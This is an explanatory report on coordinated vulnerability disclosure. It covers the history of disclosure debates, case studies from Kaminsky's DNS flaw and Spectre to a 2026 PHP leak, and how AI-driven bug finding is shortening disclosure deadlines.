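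In 1979 the government had to persuade a judge before it could stop *The Progressive* for more than a few days, and the magazine could argue its side in court. In 2026 the government needed only a letter. It took effect at once, and the public first read it when Bloomberg published it four days later. *Policy Pulse* objected that the government had published no technical threshold and offered no visible way to appeal. If the letter was a mistake, it was at least easier to undo, because Anthropic runs the models on computers it controls or rents. The company could switch them off for 18 days and then on again, which nobody can do with a printed article or a model whose weights are already public.

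Other developers learned from this case without receiving a letter themselves. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI objected to making this kind of process permanent, but delayed the wider release. In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

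## How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

Most people who find a software flaw want it fixed, although an intelligence agency may want to exploit it instead. Those who want it fixed usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means telling the software's maker and waiting for a patch before publishing. Finders and makers argued for decades before settling on this practice. It works best with one finder and one cooperative maker, and less well when many companies have to keep the same secret.

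### From locks to mailing lists

People argued about disclosing security flaws long before software existed. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition and picked two of the most trusted locks in Britain. One had been in the Bramah company's shop window for decades, with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. Hobbs took 51 hours, spread over 16 days. Some people then asked whether it was right to discuss the weaknesses of locks so openly. Charles Tomlinson answered them in an 1853 treatise that he compiled partly from Hobbs's material. He argued that rogues "are very keen in their profession" and already know more than a book could teach them, so ignorance mainly hurts honest owners. Hobbs had a commercial interest in this argument, since he sold locks that competed with the ones he had picked.

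In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread by itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers, perhaps a tenth of those connected. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT took private reports of flaws, passed them to the software makers, and published a warning once a fix was available. It set no deadline for fixes, and its warnings gave few technical details. Some system administrators complained that flaws stayed open for months or years while attackers traded them. In 1993 one of the critics, Scott Chasin, started Bugtraq, an email list where anyone could post a flaw in full.

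In 2000, a researcher who called himself Rain Forest Puppy proposed terms for a truce between researchers and software makers. Under his policy, the finder would write to the maker and allow it five working days to reply. If the maker replied and kept in touch, the finder would normally wait for the patch before publishing. If the maker did not reply or stopped communicating, the finder could publish. Lemos (2015) points out in *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* that makers could also use the policy against researchers who had given them too little time.

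Lemos credits Microsoft with coining the term "responsible disclosure" for what researchers did when they worked with makers. Many finders resented the term because it implied that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible, no matter how the maker had behaved. Some also objected to working for free, and in 2009 three well-known researchers launched a campaign called "No More Free Bugs". The dispute resumed in June 2010, when Tavis Ormandy, an engineer at Google, published a Windows flaw five days after reporting it. The next month Microsoft adopted the name "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". It still opposed publishing details before a patch, but accepted that this might be necessary if attackers were already using the flaw.

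### The best case for each side

Supporters of full disclosure make the good argument that a maker saves money by leaving a flaw unpatched while its customers bear the risk, and that publication makes the delay expensive. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued in 2007 that before researchers began publishing flaws, makers tended to dismiss reports of them as theoretical. Published exploits also help defenders. An administrator can run one to check that a patch works, and programmers can learn which mistakes to avoid.

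In an October 2001 essay, Scott Culp of Microsoft made the strongest case for letting makers decide the timing of disclosure. Several worms, including Code Red and Nimda, had just spread through flaws that researchers had described in public, in some cases with working exploits. Makers had patched these flaws before the worms appeared. Culp argued that administrators needed only the patch to protect themselves, whereas instructions for exploiting a flaw greatly helped anyone writing a worm. Chris Betz, who later ran Microsoft's security response, added that publishing details without offering a way to improve protection puts pressure on an already complicated technical environment. A maker that rushes a patch can break its customers' systems.

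Culp's argument is persuasive when a patch exists or will exist soon. But most defenders of full disclosure were thinking of software makers that had no plan to write one, and the argument is weak in those cases.

### One report, step by step

Two voluntary international standards describe how a maker should handle vulnerability reports. ISO/IEC 29147, first issued in 2014, covers receiving reports from outsiders and publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111, from 2013, covers the work inside the company, such as confirming the flaw and developing a fix. Neither standard sets a deadline for a patch.

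The circle of people who know about a flaw grows at several points before the public hears of it:

| Step | What happens | Who knows the details by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Someone notices the flaw | The finder |
| Validation | The finder reproduces it and judges how serious it is | The finder and perhaps colleagues |
| Contact | The finder sends the maker a private report | Also a few people at the maker |
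| Acknowledgement | The maker replies, checks the report and discusses dates | The same people |
| Patch | Developers write and test a fix | Also outside testers and companies that distribute the software |
| Identifier | The flaw gets a reference number | The same people, though others may see the number |
| Advisory | The maker writes instructions for users | The same people, though users may hear that an update is coming |
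| Publication | The maker releases the patch and the advisory | Everyone |

A report of a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, went through all of these steps in 2026. The company Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's models on 30 July. On 11 August, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a Calif researcher reported a way for an attacker to run code on a server without logging in. If a request used up PHP's memory at the wrong moment, PHP could leave incomplete internal data behind and later treat it as valid.

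Validation takes more effort than it used to, because AI has made plausible reports easy to write. Between July and mid-October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and rejected or merged more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. The team uses AI to sort reports, but Daubois (2026) says in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a person reads each one and tries to reproduce it before the team gives a verdict. Finders can take over some of this work. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the programme through which Calif audited PHP, security engineers review findings before maintainers see them.

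PHP accepts vulnerability reports through a private form on the software site GitHub. PHP keeps reports private until publication and promises to credit the finder. Maintainers can acknowledge a report very briefly. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises volunteers to reply quickly even when they have nothing substantial to say, and to promise only what they can deliver. The finder and maintainers also have to agree on a publication date in their messages, because GitHub's form has no field for one.

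Writing the patch took most of the ten weeks between Calif's report and publication. The flaw was in code that handles nearly every request, and a careless change could have slowed PHP down or broken the many extensions that other people maintain. Before the release, the maintainers gave the patch to companies that package PHP for their own users, so that those users could update on release day. This meant that people who had no part in finding or fixing the flaw also had to keep it secret.

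The identifier is a CVE number, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, from a catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE has run since 1999. It lets a hospital, a software maker and a government agency be sure they are discussing the same flaw. A maker can reserve a number before publishing anything about the flaw. The finished record also credits the people who worked on the flaw. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-17544*, for a lesser flaw in one of PHP's arithmetic functions, names Recep Asan as the finder, along with the people who analysed the problem and reviewed the fix. Some kinds of flaw get no number. For example, OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* excludes jailbreaks of its models.

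The advisory has to give users enough information to protect themselves. PHP's advisory in its *News Archive* (2026) lists the kinds of server affected, identifies those most at risk, and gives the version numbers to install. It describes both flaws in only a few sentences, but attackers can learn more by comparing the old code with the new. Users who have not installed the patch by the time attackers do this are in more danger than they were before the advisory was published.

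### When the maker is silent or refuses

A finder who gets no reply can try other addresses, then ask a coordinator such as CERT to approach the maker. If that fails, the finder can set a deadline and publish when it passes, preferably with advice on how to limit the damage. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* recommends that makers avoid this by publishing their own deadline and promising not to take legal action against finders who respect it. If the maker refuses to fix the flaw, the finder has to decide whether users can do anything useful with the information.

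Some makers offer finders money never to disclose a flaw. The same guide calls such an agreement inappropriate when the product is already in public use, and advises finders that they are free to turn the offer down.

Well-meaning makers can also delay a fix. A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of the memory problem in 2024, two years before Calif's report. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a drawback, and the team, which worked by consensus, couldn't agree on one. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and says the team has begun deciding by majority. An outside finder with a publication date might have forced a decision much sooner. But nobody had yet worked out how to exploit the problem, and publishing it without a fix would have invited attackers to try.

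### Why several makers make it harder

A flaw often affects many companies because they use the same code or follow the same technical standard. The first company to release a patch shows attackers where to look in the others' products. So they all have to wait until the slowest company has its patch ready, and each extra week gives someone more time to leak the flaw.

The risk of a leak also rises with the number of people who know. If each of n organisations has an independent probability p of letting the secret out, then:

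chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each organisation has a one percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 15 percent for 16 organisations and 63 percent for 100. Real leaks are not independent, and one percent is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why coordinators hesitate to include more organisations. If they leave a company out, though, its customers have no protection on the day of publication.

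### Kaminsky's DNS flaw, 2008

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a computer. An internet provider's server looks up names for its customers and stores the answers for a while. In 2008, many of these servers checked that an answer was genuine mainly by matching a number between 0 and 65,535 that they had sent with the query. An attacker could send forged answers with guessed numbers, but the genuine answer usually arrived first. The attacker then had to wait, often for hours, until the stored answer expired and the server looked up the name again.

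Early that year the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. He asked the server for names that did not exist, such as 1.example.com and 2.example.com. Each request started a new race, and each forged answer included a false address for the server in charge of all of example.com. An attacker could win within seconds and then send that provider's customers to a fake bank or intercept their email.

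Kaminsky told Paul Vixie, a leading expert on DNS software, and on 31 March sixteen people met secretly at Microsoft's headquarters to agree on a fix. Servers would send each question from a randomly chosen port, one of about 65,000 numbered channels, so that a forger had to guess the port as well, which raised the number of combinations to as many as four billion. Nobody could tell from the patch exactly what Kaminsky had found, because random ports protect against many kinds of forgery. Microsoft, Cisco and many other makers released their patches together on 8 July.

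Direct competitors had kept the secret for more than three months. Kaminsky then asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw for another 30 days, until he could explain it at a conference in August. Some would not accept that the flaw was dangerous without evidence, since DNS forgery was an old subject. Kaminsky briefed two sceptics in private, and they vouched for him.

On 21 July another researcher, Thomas Dullien, published a nearly correct guess. The security company Matasano, where one of the two briefed sceptics worked, then accidentally posted a full explanation it had prepared in advance. It took the page down, but others had already copied it, and working exploits appeared within days. By the end of the month attackers had redirected customers of an AT&T server in Texas.

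Administrators therefore had 13 days to install the patch before the details came out, less than half of what Kaminsky wanted. In the first days, most visitors who tested their provider on his website had a vulnerable server, but by late July only about half did. The share across the whole internet was probably higher, since people who visit such a site are likely to be more careful than average. The arrangement worked well until the patches were out, partly because everyone in the group needed the others to keep quiet. Dullien was a skilled outsider who had promised nothing, and once he knew that a flaw existed, he needed only two weeks to find it.

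### Spectre and Meltdown, 2017 to 2018

On 1 June 2017 Jann Horn, of Google's Project Zero, told Intel, AMD and Arm about a family of flaws in their processors, now known as Meltdown and Spectre. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them in advance. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in its fast memory. By measuring how long that memory takes to respond, a program can work out data it isn't allowed to read. An attacker can use Meltdown to read the operating system's memory, and Spectre to make another program leak its own. Other groups, including one at Graz University of Technology, later found the same flaws independently.

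Replacing the processors in hundreds of millions of computers was impractical, so operating systems, browsers and cloud services all had to work around the flaws. The companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, more than seven months after Horn's report. Project Zero extended its normal deadline to allow for this unusually long embargo.

Intel and the others told a small group of large companies about the flaws. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Intel's early list included the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, while American security officials learned of the flaws from the press. Intel told Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting them. That meant the government didn't need to act at once, but a Chinese company might still have passed the information to its own government. Smaller cloud providers also learned of the flaws from the news. The developers of FreeBSD,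 a free operating system, heard in late December, and the developers of OpenBSD, a related system, were not told at all.

Linux developers had to do much of their work in public. They presented the fix for Meltdown as a defence against a weaker attack that the Graz group had already described. But experienced readers noticed that the developers were accepting, in an unusual hurry, a large change that slowed computers down. This made little sense unless there was a secret, and readers inferred one, much as Georgy Flerov had inferred a secret project in 1942 from missing papers. Shortly after Christmas, an AMD engineer explained in a public message why his company's processors did not need the fix, and mentioned the kind of guessing ahead that was at fault. The Register, a technology news site, reported on 2 January that Intel processors had a serious flaw. A researcher in Amsterdam soon reproduced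 the attack, and the companies published on 3 January, six days early.

Seven months were not enough to produce reliable patches. On 22 January Intel advised customers to stop installing some of its updates because they made computers restart unexpectedly. Telling more companies in advance might have caught such problems sooner, but the news would probably also have leaked sooner. Six more days of secrecy would have made little difference to the companies left out, since nobody had planned to tell them before the public.

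### Makers who go to court

In 2008, two organisations sued to stop researchers from describing flaws in public transport cards. Both cases depended partly on whether the harm would come from the description or from the flaw itself.

Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands had worked out the secret cipher of the MIFARE Classic and could read and copy cards that used the chip. The Dutch company NXP sold it for transport and building passes, including London's Oyster card. The researchers told NXP and the Dutch government in March and planned to publish a scientific paper in October. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to forbid publication.

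The court refused on 18 July. It held that freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights protected the paper, and that a ban would require a pressing social need. It found a strong public interest in research on the security of a chip that so many people relied on. In its view, NXP's losses would come from having made and sold a faulty chip, not from the article. That reasoning is persuasive for NXP's own losses, but less so for those of a transport operator that had bought the chip in good faith and couldn't replace millions of cards by October. The researchers had at least given operators seven months to add other checks, and two other researchers had already described part of the cipher in December 2007.

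The Boston case went differently at first. Three MIT students planned to speak at the DEF CON hacker conference on 10 August about flaws in the city's subway tickets and cards. The transit authority sued them on 8 August. After a hearing the next day, a judge barred the students for ten days from giving out anything that would materially help someone attack the fare system, and they cancelled the talk.

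The authority relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids knowingly transmitting a program or information that damages a computer. On 19 August a second judge, George O'Toole, let the order lapse. He thought the law probably covered sending harmful code to a computer, not giving a talk. He was also not convinced that the authority had shown the financial loss the law required. He did not need to decide whether the order had violated the students' right to free speech.

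By then the conference was over, so the authority had prevented the talk without winning its case. Much of the information still became public, because the organisers had already handed out the slides on disc and the authority's lawyers had attached the students' confidential report to their public court filing. The authority's complaint about short notice was fair, since the students had met its staff less than a week before the planned talk, but its lawsuit spread the information further. The students later agreed to help the authority improve its system.

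Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and a researcher who expects a lawsuit has a reason to publish anonymously or say nothing.

### The PHP leak and OpenAI's five stages

By October 2026 the PHP patch was ready, and the maintainers had scheduled its release for the 22nd. On the afternoon of the 20th, people began to post the identifying numbers of two related flaws online, without technical details. One of them, a self-employed consultant, later apologised. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, he says his contact told him there was no embargo, and that someone had told her the same. The maintainers brought the release forward by a day and announced it in advance. Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release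 is coming today* (2026) relayed the notice, which did not describe the flaws, and advised administrators to assume that every installation might be affected.

That evening Calif accidentally posted a video of its exploit working. The next morning, more than six hours before the agreed time, the security company Chainguard released ready-to-run copies of PHP with the fix. Like other distributors, it had received the patch in advance. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports the PHP Foundation's complaint that attackers could now reverse-engineer these copies while most users still had no patch.

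Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, replied that there were already reports of exploitation, and that he had made the fix public instead of giving it only to his customers. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not hold up. Later evidence partly supports Lorenc. According to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, Amazon found that someone had tried an exploit against one of its decoy servers on 17 October, three days before the numbers leaked. Nobody knows how the attacker got the exploit. Still, one attempt against a decoy is weak evidence of widespread attacks, and Chainguard's release protected only people who could switch to its copies at short notice. If Lorenc thought the embargo had failed, he had a good case for asking the maintainers to release at once, but a much weaker case for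 deciding alone to publish the fix.

The damage was smaller than many people feared. London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services took websites offline as a precaution. About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. One likely reason is that servers randomize their memory layout, which makes these flaws hard to exploit remotely. A leak of a simpler flaw could have caused much more damage.

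On the day of the release, OpenAI proposed a procedure for critical flaws in software that many other products depend on. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and develop a fix, and use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that can protect many others get advance notice. A hosting company might test a temporary defence, or a security company might write filters that block attacks.
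3. The group brings in government agencies.
4. Once the fix and the plans for publication are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. The maintainers release the patch, and the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

OpenAI would choose who hears early based on an organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to prepare, and whether it can handle sensitive information. It would apply the same criteria to comparable organisations, and the maintainers would have the final say. Each participant would get only what its job requires, which might be a list of warning signs for one and a working exploit for another. The group would reconsider the date if the flaw leaked, attackers began using it, a public patch revealed it, or work on the fix stalled. A rule about stalled work might have helped PHP in 2024 if someone outside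 the security team had known about the problem.

The first criterion makes sense, because one company that filters traffic for many websites can protect all of them with a single rule, but it also favours large companies. Their customers would be safe on the day of publication, while a small hosting company might learn of the flaw only in the fourth stage or when the public does, much as small cloud providers did with Meltdown. The maintainers who judge which companies can keep a secret may be a few overworked volunteers. Chainguard would presumably have met all three criteria. The usual penalty for breaking an embargo is exclusion from the next one, which was also the only penalty in Szilard's pact of 1939.

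Telling governments before most operators lets them warn public services and help them prepare. But it carries another risk, because an intelligence agency may see the report too, and the maintainers need to know whether one will. For PHP, the group told several American bodies and some foreign partners.

OpenAI asked for advice on several open questions. It did not settle how long the secrecy should last, and its policy for flaws it finds in other people's software, *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), leaves the time open-ended by default. It asked how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of leaks, and what to do about old versions that makers no longer support. PHP 8.1 and earlier versions got no official fix, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. OpenAI also asked whether a government or an operator that has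 lost administrative access to its own system should be allowed to break in through the flaw and patch it. In the long run, it imagines permanent scanning of the whole internet that would alert the owners of vulnerable systems or patch the systems automatically.

Maintainers, several companies and government agencies worked for two months on the two PHP flaws. Less than a month after the release, PHP's developers published another set of urgent patches. Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws* counts 18 numbered vulnerabilities fixed in the newest version, several of them critical. A procedure that needs so much negotiation for each serious flaw will be hard to repeat every few weeks.

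## Deadlines and the chance that someone else finds the same flaw

OpenAI's procedure doesn't specify how long the finder and the maker of the software should keep a flaw secret. Many finders set a disclosure deadline, a date on which they publish even if the maker has no patch. The right deadline depends on how fast the maker can write a patch and how likely someone else is to find the flaw in the meantime. For about a decade, the usual compromise was 90 days. In November 2026, Google and Anthropic both announced that they would cut this to 30 days for serious flaws, because AI had made it much more likely that someone else would find them.

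### Who pays for a delay

Supporters of full disclosure wanted publicity to pressure software makers into fixing flaws quickly. A deadline creates the same pressure, but the maker knows the publication date in advance and has time to release a patch first.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a 2008 paper by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, models this economically. A planner, such as the coordination centre CERT, decides how long to protect the maker from publicity, and the maker then decides when to release a patch. Makers bear only part of the harm to their customers, so they patch later than is best for society. The planner can make them patch sooner by shortening the protected period.

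Google (2010) proposed a limit of 60 days for critical flaws. It thought that after about two months, most users would be better off knowing enough to take precautions, such as switching off the affected service. It said the limit was not a punishment for slow software makers. Google changed the limit to 90 days in 2015.

### What happened when Google set deadlines

For more than a decade before Google created Project Zero, its team for finding flaws in widely used software, its researchers let makers choose when a flaw would be disclosed. Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took over six months and that some makers never fixed the flaw. The team instead gave every maker 90 days before disclosure. From February 2015, it could add 14 days if a maker was about to release a patch.

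Between then and July 2025, the team counted 1,927 flaws under this rule. Makers fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period, or 96.9 percent in total. Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. Schoen (2022) calculates that the average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days for those reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021.

These figures probably overstate what a deadline would achieve for other finders. Schoen notes that makers may respond unusually fast to Project Zero because its reports are reliable and they know it will publish. Project Zero also says that some makers fix the flaws it reports before others that have no deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people reported. The figures also lack a comparison group of similar flaws that Project Zero reported without a deadline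 over the same years.

Publishing the 60 unfixed flaws could have helped attackers, but Project Zero argued that it made little difference because a typical report described only one part of a working attack, and an attacker skilled enough to build the rest could usually find another way in. This argument holds only if few flaws miss the deadline and turning a report into an attack takes a lot of skilled work, and both conditions were in doubt by late 2026.

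### Does publicity speed up patches or attacks?

The best-known evidence on patches comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), which used records from CERT and the security website SecurityFocus to estimate disclosure's effect on how quickly software makers release patches. Disclosure made a maker 137 percent more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Makers patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source projects were faster than companies that keep their code secret.

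The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the study's data on flaws from 2001 to 2003 and got a curve that did not fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. The curve could mislead, though, if finders tend to report the worst flaws privately and makers patch the worst flaws first. Private reports would then appear to get faster patches even if publicity speeds up every patch. Arora and colleagues considered severity separately, so their estimate deserves more weight than the curve. But nobody assigned flaws to public or private disclosure at random, and makers in those years had much less practice at handling reports than they do now.

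Attackers respond to disclosure as well. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) estimated how often attackers targeted a flaw while it was secret, after publication and after a patch. Flaws that were public and patched attracted the most attacks on average. Attacks fell when a maker patched a flaw that was already public, but when it patched a secret one, they jumped and then gradually declined, probably because attackers learned about the flaw from the patch.

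*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares flaws that finders published in full with flaws they disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets, and the first attack was likely to come sooner. A Temple University course summary of the paper adds that the total number of attacks did not change. The attacks came earlier, when fewer users would have installed a patch.

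Together, these studies support keeping a flaw private until a firm deadline, rather than publishing it immediately or keeping it secret indefinitely. They aren't enough to decide whether the deadline should be 90 days or 30, and all their data comes from before attackers had AI tools.

### The patch gap

Even when a maker meets its deadline, users are exposed during the patch gap, the time between a patch's release and its installation, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw. With open-source software, attackers can sometimes start before the release, because outsiders can see changes to the code as developers make them. Schoen looked at 75 flaws in the code of three web browsers. Chrome's developers took about 5 days on average to put a fix into the public code and another 25 to release it to users. For WebKit, the basis of Apple's Safari, the fix was visible for an average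 of 61 days before users could get it. Firefox's developers hold security fixes back from the public code to shorten the time they are visible before release.

A fix can be delayed further when one company's code goes into another company's product. A chip maker may fix its driver, for example, but a phone owner stays exposed until the phone maker adds the fix to an update. Tim Willis of Project Zero called this the upstream patch gap in 2025, when the team began to announce that it had reported a flaw within about a week of doing so. Willis said the announcement would name the maker, the product and the deadline but give no technical details. Companies that used the product would then know to ask about a fix.

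Project Zero had changed its mind about whether to allow extra time for installing patches. In 2020 it tried publishing a flaw's details on day 90 regardless of when the patch came out. It hoped makers would produce patches sooner, because that would give their users longer to install them before the details came out. According to The Verge's *Google Project Zero will give a 30-day grace period*, the team saw no significant change in how quickly makers produced patches, and makers still worried about details coming out before most users were safe.

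Willis (2021) announced the replacement, known as 90+30. If a maker released a patch within 90 days, Project Zero waited 30 days after the patch before publishing, so a flaw patched on day 47 would become public on day 77. Willis said he wanted to start with limits that most makers could meet and then lower them gradually.

### How likely is rediscovery?

The simplest way to estimate the risk of rediscovery during an embargo is to suppose that other people find the flaw at a constant rate r. The chance that at least one of them finds it within time T is then:

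chance of rediscovery = 1 − e^(−rT)

Researchers usually report the share of flaws that someone else finds within a year. If that share is p, then r = −ln(1 − p) per year.

In 2017 RAND, an American research institute, published an estimate based on rare access to a private collection of zero-day vulnerabilities and exploits. These stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, and each flaw had about a 5.7 percent chance per year of being found and disclosed by someone else. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo is 1.4 percent. This would make 90 days look very safe, and would also help intelligence agencies justify keeping secret the flaws they find.

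Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris got a much higher figure that year from public records of more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. In the revised version of their paper, someone else independently found 15 to 20 percent of flaws within a year. At 20 percent a year, the formula gives a 5.4 percent chance within 90 days.

But their Android figures don't fit a constant rate. They found that 13.9 percent of Android flaws had a second finder within 60 days, 20 percent within 90 days and only slightly more within 120. Rediscoveries were bunched soon after the first report, perhaps because several people were looking at the same code with the same methods. The risk during an embargo can therefore be several times higher than an estimate based on a yearly rate. For a yearly rate of 20 percent, the formula gives about a 5 percent chance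 of a second finder within 90 days, roughly a quarter of what they found for Android.

The two studies' results differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. RAND studied flaws held by people who built exploits and kept them private, and who presumably preferred flaws that others would struggle to find. It could detect a rediscovery only when someone made the flaw public. Herr and his colleagues counted duplicate reports of flaws in popular software, where companies paid many outsiders to look. Some of those flaws would have been easy to find. Neither group could count rediscoveries by attackers who kept quiet, which do the most harm.

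Finders should be wary of using one rediscovery rate for all flaws. Someone else is probably much more likely to find a simple mistake in a popular program than a subtle one in obscure code. The chance also rises when many people start using the same new tool, as they did in 2026.

### Eleven reports in six weeks

In April 2026 the security researcher Himanshu Anand told an online store that customers could complete purchases without paying. The company replied that he was the eleventh person to report this in about six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. A person who sorts such reports said that once someone uses an AI tool to find a flaw, nearly identical reports arrive within days.

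Ten earlier reports in six weeks is an average of one every 4.2 days. If that rate were steady, there would be about a 70 percent chance that someone else would find the flaw within five days of a given discovery, and a 90-day embargo would be nearly pointless.

One case proves little about flaws in general. Anand described this one because it was striking, and people rarely write blog posts about flaws that no one else reported. The mistake was also easy to find, since the store accepted a customer's own message as proof of payment. The ten reports may not have come at a steady rate, or been fully independent if several people used the same tool with similar instructions. Outsiders cannot check the story, because Anand did not name the company while the flaw was still open.

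There is some better evidence that AI-assisted finders are duplicating each other's work. In June, Garrity reviewed the flaws that Anthropic had found with its Claude models and made public, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. He noticed several patches that appeared to predate Anthropic's report to the maintainers, which suggests that somebody else had found the flaw first. In one case, the company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but it has published no rate that could replace the 2017 estimates.

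### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

That spring, two Linux flaws suggested that even a very short embargo could fail. On 29 April, a team called Xint Code published details of a flaw named Copy Fail, which let an ordinary user take full control of a Linux computer. It affected nearly every version of Linux released since 2017. A researcher on the team had noticed how one part of the system handled data in memory, and an AI scan then found the flaw in about an hour. Attackers needed only a 732-byte script to use it. Within days, Iranian attackers were using it to take over servers, according to The Decoder.

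A week later another researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, was preparing to disclose Dirty Frag, a pair of flaws of the same kind in Linux's networking code. He agreed a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute Linux so that they could release patches together. Within hours, somebody outside the agreement published details. Kim then released his own account and exploit, before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

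The Decoder attributes the leak to people who had found the same class of flaw independently. This is plausible because Copy Fail had just shown Linux researchers what kind of mistake to look for. But Kim had also submitted patches in public, and someone could have worked out the flaw from those. If so, Dirty Frag is better evidence of how much patches reveal than of independent rediscovery. In either case, the distributors could have lost the five days even if they had all kept their promises.

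Anand tested the other danger himself. After the makers of React, a widely used tool for building websites, published several security patches, he used a language model to compare the old and new code. He had a working exploit in 30 minutes, and he says this used to take an experienced specialist days. His exploit could only crash a server, and he ran it against a test program on his own machine, so his result doesn't show that every patch can be turned into a serious attack that quickly.

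Attackers exploited some flaws quickly even before they used AI. Google Cloud reports that in an earlier set of flaws known to have been attacked, 42 percent were first attacked after the patch came out, often within hours or a few days. Attackers exploited two flaws from 2018 within hours. But somebody had considered these flaws worth the effort. With a language model, attackers may be able to exploit many more flaws as quickly, and they need less skill.

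### The deadlines announced in November 2026

Project Zero announced its new policy on 13 November, and Anthropic followed three days later. The details below come from Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for others, if reported from 1 January 2027 |
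| Full details after an early patch | On the deadline | Generally 30 days after the patch |
| Extra time for the maker | No grace period, though hardware may get an exception | 14 days on request if the maker is making progress, and more in unusual cases |
| Flaws already under attack | 7 days, under Google's separate policy | 7 days, with up to 7 more on request |
| Role of severity | None | Decides the deadline, and Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating |

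Both organisations say that AI has made rediscovery more likely. In a post quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Anthropic said that older policies assumed people would write fixes at human speed and that independent rediscovery was unlikely. It no longer accepts either assumption. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero wrote that a flaw reported now puts users at much higher immediate risk than one reported a year ago.

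Under the formula, the chance of rediscovery depends on the rate multiplied by the length of the embargo, so cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 cancels out a threefold rise in the rate. If AI has raised the rate more than threefold, users face a greater risk during a 30-day embargo than they used to face in 90 days. Nobody has a good current estimate of the rate, so 30 days is better understood as a judgement about what makers might manage than as a calculated optimum.

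Project Zero gave two other reasons for its change. It now assumes that attackers can exploit a patch as soon as it appears, which it calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". On that view, waiting a month to publish the details gives users a false sense of security and withholds useful information from defenders. The team is also finding several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and can't keep negotiating with makers over whether each one counts as fixed. It will still track fixes, but they will no longer affect when it publishes the details.

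Anthropic disagrees with Project Zero about whether to wait after a patch before publishing details. It shortened its own wait from 45 days to 30 but didn't drop it, because users need time to install the patch before detailed attack instructions are public. Project Zero is probably right that the wait does little against skilled attackers. It may still help against people who would copy a published exploit but wouldn't bother to study a patch, even with an AI model to help. The older finding that full disclosure speeds up attacks gives some support to Anthropic's caution, though this effect may shrink as the tools improve.

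They also disagree about severity. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Project Zero's argument that severity affects how much a flaw can harm users but not how likely attackers are to discover it. This is a good reason not to assume that a minor flaw will stay secret longer. But the expected harm from a delay is the chance of rediscovery multiplied by the damage, so a maintainer with ten open reports should normally fix the worst one first, and shorter deadlines for more severe flaws encourage that.

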